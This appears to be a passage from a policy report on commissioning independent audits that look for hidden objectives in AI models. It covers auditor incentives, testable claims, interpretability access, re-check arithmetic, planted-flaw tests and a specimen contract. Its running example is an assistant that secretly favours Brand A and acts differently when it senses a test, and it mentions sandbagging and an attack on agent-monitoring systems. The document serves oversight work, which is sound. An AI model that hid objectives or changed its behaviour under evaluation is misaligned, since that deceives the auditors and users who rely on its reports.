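Government auditors have no contract to lose and could have legal power to demand access. They can handle secrets that a private firm could not. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and their auditors may hope to work for those companies later. Officials may also want their country's AI industry to succeed, or withhold a finding on security grounds. Even under the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers, the public couldn't use freedom-of-information law to obtain the reports the government holds.

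The evidence for government audits is less direct than the evidence for assigned auditors. Foreign audit firms seem to have improved once the PCAOB could inspect them, but its inspectors checked private auditors rather than replacing them. Changes to the PCAOB's leadership and budget since 2025 also show that a public body can come under political pressure.

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if a hidden flaw causes a covered loss. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden objective, an audit has a 60% chance of finding it, and an undetected objective has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million claim. If finding the objective prevents the claim, the audit saves the insurer an average of

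0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 × $100 million = $120,000

The insurer would pay up to that amount for the audit. But if the policy covered only $10 million, the audit would be worth $12,000 to the insurer, even if the public could lose far more. Many harms would never lead to a claim. For example, a shopper who paid $50 too much for a Brand A laptop would probably never find out why. The worst harms could exceed what any insurer can pay. Insurers also compete for customers and might offer an easier audit to win a large developer's business.

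Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks and require explicit cover when they buy from frontier developers. This would give insurers more reason to care about audits, but the case for insurer-led audits is still mostly theoretical.

A pooled levy with assigned auditors seems the best of the four models if a government can require developers to take part. Until then, developers could let an outside body choose the auditor from a list of qualified teams. They could also give the auditor a fixed contract of several years that they can't cancel because of the auditor's findings. DeAngelo's theory supports such a contract, but the longer term would also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

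### A claim that the auditor can test

An auditor could disprove the claim "The assistant has no hidden objective" by finding one, but no amount of searching would prove it true. A narrower claim would be that signs of a test change the share of the assistant's laptop recommendations that go to Brand A by less than five percentage points. To test this, the auditor could compare the assistant's answers to past requests from real customers, which contain no signs of a test, with its answers to requests that do contain them.

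The wording also determines how much data the auditor needs. With 5,000 conversations of each kind and Brand A's share near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) ≈ 0.02

or about two percentage points. If the measured difference is one point, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true difference is below five. If it is four points, the auditor can't support the claim, but hasn't disproved it either. The commission should say in advance that the auditor must report such a result as inconclusive. Otherwise the auditor might describe it as a pass.

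This test measures only outputs. For an interpretability audit, the commission needs a second claim, about what happens inside the model. For example, the developer could claim that no component that responds to signs of a test has a large effect on brand choice. The auditor would look for components that respond to those signs, alter them and measure the effect on brand choice.

Narrow claims can also help a developer avoid trouble, because an audit of laptop recommendations could miss a bias in phone recommendations. The fund or regulator should therefore write the claim after hearing from both the auditor and the developer. It should also reserve time for the auditor to search openly for anything suspicious. British penetration testers have complained that clients narrow their tests, which supports this rule, though much of what they reported was hearsay.

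### Version, access and tools

The commission should identify the exact model under audit, including any software that changes its inputs or outputs. Testing an earlier version can save time before a release, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considered doing much of the institute's testing on "proxy" models similar to the final one. But it acknowledged that nobody had settled how to define similarity. Even a short round of further training could affect a hidden objective, so a clean report on a proxy shouldn't count as a report on the final model.

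*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) divides access into four levels: black-box, grey-box, de facto white-box and white-box. Grey-box access might include some activations or the probabilities behind each word. With de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. This would suit most interpretability audits because it allows the auditor to use probes, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions.

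The evidence for this rule is fairly direct but depends on the claim being tested. Goyal and colleagues found that one layer of activations was nearly enough to detect familiar kinds of lies. In AuditBench, black-box tools did best. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar objective can't know in advance which layer or tool will help, so it needs wide access. It should also be able to search the training data, since doing so seems to have helped in the test by Marks and colleagues.

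Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any additional request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. Their report describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot shows that inside access can produce useful findings, but it had no comparison team outside the company, so we can't tell how many of the findings depended on that access.

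The auditor should choose the tools. Before seeing the results, it should register its main analyses, including the layers it will read, the thresholds it will use and the baselines it will run. The lie-probe studies are direct evidence that such choices can reverse a finding, but nobody has tested whether registration improves commercial audits.

### When the auditor may stop

A fixed fee rewards an auditor for stopping early, so the contract should set a minimum amount of work that doesn't depend on the results. For example, it might require the auditor to complete every registered analysis and 200 hours of open search.

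The auditor could stop early if it disproved the claim, but not because its first three analyses found nothing. If it ran out of time with a suspicious component unexplained, it would report the component and what remained to be tested. A fund could set money aside for that extra work, so that following a lead didn't reduce the auditor's profit.

The case for a stopping rule comes mainly from theory and from the calculation in which an auditor stopped at the first reassuring analysis. In Gujarat, auditors who charged too little to cover the cost of the measurements apparently skipped them, which supports checking that the auditor did the work. But a time requirement alone is weak protection, because an interpretability auditor could fill its 200 hours with easy tests.

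### What the report should contain

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what frontier assessments should disclose: the system tested, the tools and resources available, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, and the checks on the results. An interpretability report should also disclose every analysis the auditor ran, including those that failed or contradicted its conclusions. Readers could then see whether the auditor had chosen the most reassuring of several probes.

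A list of what the auditor did not examine is just as useful. If the shopping assistant's auditor never saw the training data or tested only English conversations, the auditor should say so beside the report's conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to describe any material limit on their scope, access or information. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI and calls it "meta-transparency".

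Disclosure has had limited success in financial auditing, where investors hardly reacted when auditors began describing their most difficult judgements. A list of refused requests would at least give readers new information. But a retailer with no interpretability expertise may not know how much a missing layer of activations matters, so the auditor should explain how each gap affects the conclusion.

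The report also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the developer retrains the shopping assistant in April, it should stop advertising the clean report from March until someone has tested the new version.

### How many audits to re-check

Re-checks can deter an auditor from hiding a flaw if they are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false clean report is worth $300,000 to the auditor, in future contracts and other favours. A regulator re-checks a random share c of audits. Each re-check of a false report has a 60% chance of exposing it, and the auditor then pays a $2 million penalty. The average cost of a false report to the auditor is

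c × 0.6 × $2,000,000 = c × $1,200,000

For this to be at least $300,000, the regulator must re-check at least 300,000/1,200,000 = 25% of audits.

| Chance that a re-check exposes a false report | Share of audits to re-check with a $2 million penalty | Penalty needed if the regulator re-checks 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | $1.3 million |
| 60% | 25% | $2 million |
| 30% | 50% | $4 million |
| 10% | Not possible | $12 million |

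In the last row, a $2 million penalty wouldn't be enough to deter a false report even if every audit were re-checked. The table also shows why fines can't deal with very large conflicts of interest. If a false report raised the chance of a $5 billion acquisition by one percentage point, it would be worth $50 million to the auditor's owners. If 25% of audits were re-checked and re-checks caught 60% of false reports, the penalty would have to be about $333 million, which a start-up couldn't pay. It would make more sense not to let that auditor audit that developer.

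A re-check also has to distinguish a hidden finding from an honest mistake. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and an honest auditor misses 40% of them. If the regulator re-checks 25% of audits and finds 60% of the missed flaws, it will catch a miss in

0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6%

of the honest auditor's work. With a $2 million penalty for every miss, that costs the auditor an average of $12,000 per audit. It could add this to its fee, but a single penalty might bankrupt a small firm. The large penalty should therefore apply only if records show that the auditor left out a finding or didn't do the work it reported.

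The most relevant evidence again comes from Gujarat, though the back-checks there were introduced with other changes and used instruments that gave clearer answers than interpretability methods do. Penalties do little to prevent unconscious bias, though a second team could find the resulting mistakes.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It doesn't require the department to re-check a random share of audits or to use a different verifier, so regulations would have to add both requirements. It sets fines for developers but not for verifiers. Verifiers would mainly risk losing their licences, which would be a weak deterrent for those that earn little from AI audits.

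### Testing auditors with planted flaws

A second auditor's re-check shows whether the two agree, but both could miss the same flaw. Testing auditors on models with deliberately planted flaws can measure how often they find flaws, because the tester knows which flaws are there.

Suppose a fund wants to show with 95% confidence that an auditor finds more than 80% of a certain kind of flaw. If the test allows no misses, the auditor must find 14 out of 14 flaws. An auditor whose true detection rate is exactly 80% would do that with probability 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%, but would find 13 out of 13 with probability 0.8¹³ = 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. If the test allows one miss, the auditor must find 21 out of 22.

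Many good auditors would fail a test that requires finding all 14 flaws. An auditor that finds 90% of flaws has only a 23% chance of passing. The threshold may also be too high for current methods, since the best tool in AuditBench found the flaw in 58% of runs. Finding five out of five flaws would be enough to show a rate above 50%. A fund could start with that requirement and raise it as tools improve.

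The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent examples of the kind auditors will meet in practice. Fourteen versions of the same brand bias would reveal much less than 14 different flaws. The test also needs sound models, or an auditor could pass by reporting a flaw in every one. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who raised no false alarms on 14 sound models would show a false-alarm rate below 20%. The first stage of the sandbagging test by Taylor and colleagues took an average of 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, all 28 models would take about 900 person-hours.

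An open exam measures how well auditors work when they know they are being tested. The card-payment scanners passed their council's exam and still certified a shop with many security flaws. To measure how well auditors usually work, the fund should sometimes give one a model with a planted flaw without saying it is a test. This is easier if the fund assigns the auditors, because it can mix test models with real ones. The developer would have to help prepare a convincing copy, and the fund would need to make sure nobody at the company warned the auditor.

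Researchers have direct evidence that planted flaws can expose weak interpretability methods. They have much weaker evidence that a method that scores well on planted flaws will also find real hidden objectives, because planting a flaw can make it unusually easy to detect. The fund should therefore plant flaws in several ways and publish the results for each.

### A second team and the evidence it needs

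For the most important claims, a second team could run its own audit before reading the first team's report. It should repeat a sample of the first team's calculations but also choose its own tools, because agreement between the teams would be weak evidence if both used the same autoencoder and labels.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to bring in several evaluators and let them explain how their conclusions differ. The dispute over small networks that combine permutations supports this, because later teams found problems in explanations that had looked convincing. Separate reports would also make it harder for one team to rely on the other's work, as may happen in Denmark's joint financial audits. But two teams may cost nearly twice as much as one and compete for the same few specialists.

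A second team can do little to check an audit if the developer has deleted or deactivated the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. The developer should keep an exact copy of every model that an auditor has examined, along with the software needed to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which is cheap to store. The auditor should keep its code, random seeds, test conversations and notes on abandoned analyses. The second team can recompute most activations from these materials.

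Under the FRONTIER Act, developers and verifiers would keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The EU code's ten years would be better for audits that look for hidden objectives, because a flaw could take years to surface. The commissioning agreement should list which materials to keep, since neither period helps if nobody specifies them. The case for retention comes from financial auditing, where inspectors work from the auditor's papers. An outside body should hold a sealed copy so that an auditor can't revise its papers before an inspection, as KPMG staff did.

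### Whether customers get the audited model

Even a thorough audit can mislead readers if customers use a different model from the one tested. To help prevent this, the auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights it tests, which is a short string calculated from the file that changes if even one weight changes. Some processors can issue a statement of what a server has loaded, signed with a key that the server's owner can't read. If the hash in that statement matches the published one, the server is running the audited weights.

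Developers often serve a compressed version of a model to save money. Its hash would differ from the original's even if the two behaved almost identically, so the auditor should test the version that customers use. The hash covers only the weights, so the signed statement should also include any hidden instructions, filters or software that sends some requests to another model.

As a cheaper check, the auditor could open an ordinary customer account and send 500 of the audit's questions to the public assistant. Comparing the answers with 500 from the audited copy would reveal a difference in Brand A's share of more than about six percentage points. It would miss a smaller difference or one that affected only a few customers.

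Wirecard shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on its client to prove that something exists. The study by Goyal and colleagues is more direct evidence, because auditors often failed to notice substituted answers even when they could see every layer. This finding supports checking the model's identity, but it doesn't show how well signed statements would work against a developer determined to cheat.

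### Who inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could choose which audits to inspect, organise the planted-flaw tests and publish each auditor's results. They also propose levels of accreditation and certificates for specialities, so a firm that can review safety procedures would not automatically qualify to search a model for hidden objectives.

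The FRONTIER Act would give much of this role to the Department of Commerce. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Like Bova's proposal to take back payments, this would penalise verifiers for unreported problems, whether they had hidden them or not looked for them. It would depend just as heavily on the problems being discovered. It could also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every minor concern, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

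The bill would separately protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That could attract more firms to a market that needs them, but it would leave careless auditors with less to lose.

Studies of the PCAOB suggest that inspections improve audits, although auditors may also learn to do just enough to pass. Inspecting AI audits would be harder because the inspectors would come from the same few research groups as the auditors. Inspectors would need a cooling-off period before they could work for an auditor, and some inspections should be unannounced.

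### A specimen commission

This commission is for the biased shopping assistant. It assumes that an independent fund assigns the auditor, and its figures are illustrative.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | The fund chooses the auditor at random from qualified teams without ties to the developer. The developer may object only for a stated security reason, and the fund decides. |
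| Fee and contract | The fund pays $500,000 per audit for three years. Findings can't affect the fee or end the contract. The auditor accepts no other work or investment from the developer during the contract or for two years afterwards. |
| First claim | Signs of a test change Brand A's share of laptop recommendations by less than five percentage points. |
| Second claim | No component that responds to signs of a test changes that share by five points or more when the auditor alters it, after allowing for the effect of equally large random changes. |
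| Model | The auditor records the hash of the weights that customers use, and lists the instructions, filters and other software around them. |
| Access | The auditor can read and alter all activations on the developer's computers, search the training data, use past customer requests with names removed, and speak privately to staff. The developer gives written reasons for any refusal. |
| Tests | The auditor compares 5,000 real requests with 5,000 that contain signs of a test. It registers its main analyses in advance, explores half the data and tests its explanations on the other half. It repeats the analysis on a model with scrambled weights. |
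| Stopping rule | The auditor completes every registered analysis and 200 hours of open search, unless it disproves a claim sooner. It reports unresolved leads, and the fund can pay for more time. |
| Report | The fund and the developer receive the report on the same day, and the fund publishes it within 30 days. The developer may request redactions for trade secrets, privacy or security, but not to hide a finding. The fund decides. |
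| Contents | For each claim, the auditor writes "supported", "disproved" or "inconclusive". It lists all analyses, refused requests and redactions, and everything it did not examine, including products other than laptops. It also gives its detection and false-alarm rates in planted-flaw tests. |
| Checks | The fund gives each audit a 25% chance of a repeat by a second team. It may also assign the auditor a copy trained to favour Brand B without saying so. Hiding a finding or inventing work costs the auditor $2 million. |
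| Records | The developer keeps the model and its software for ten years. The fund holds a sealed copy of the auditor's code, data and notes for the same period. |
| Expiry | The report lapses when the developer changes the weights or the listed software. Until then, the fund checks the public assistant every month through ordinary customer accounts. |
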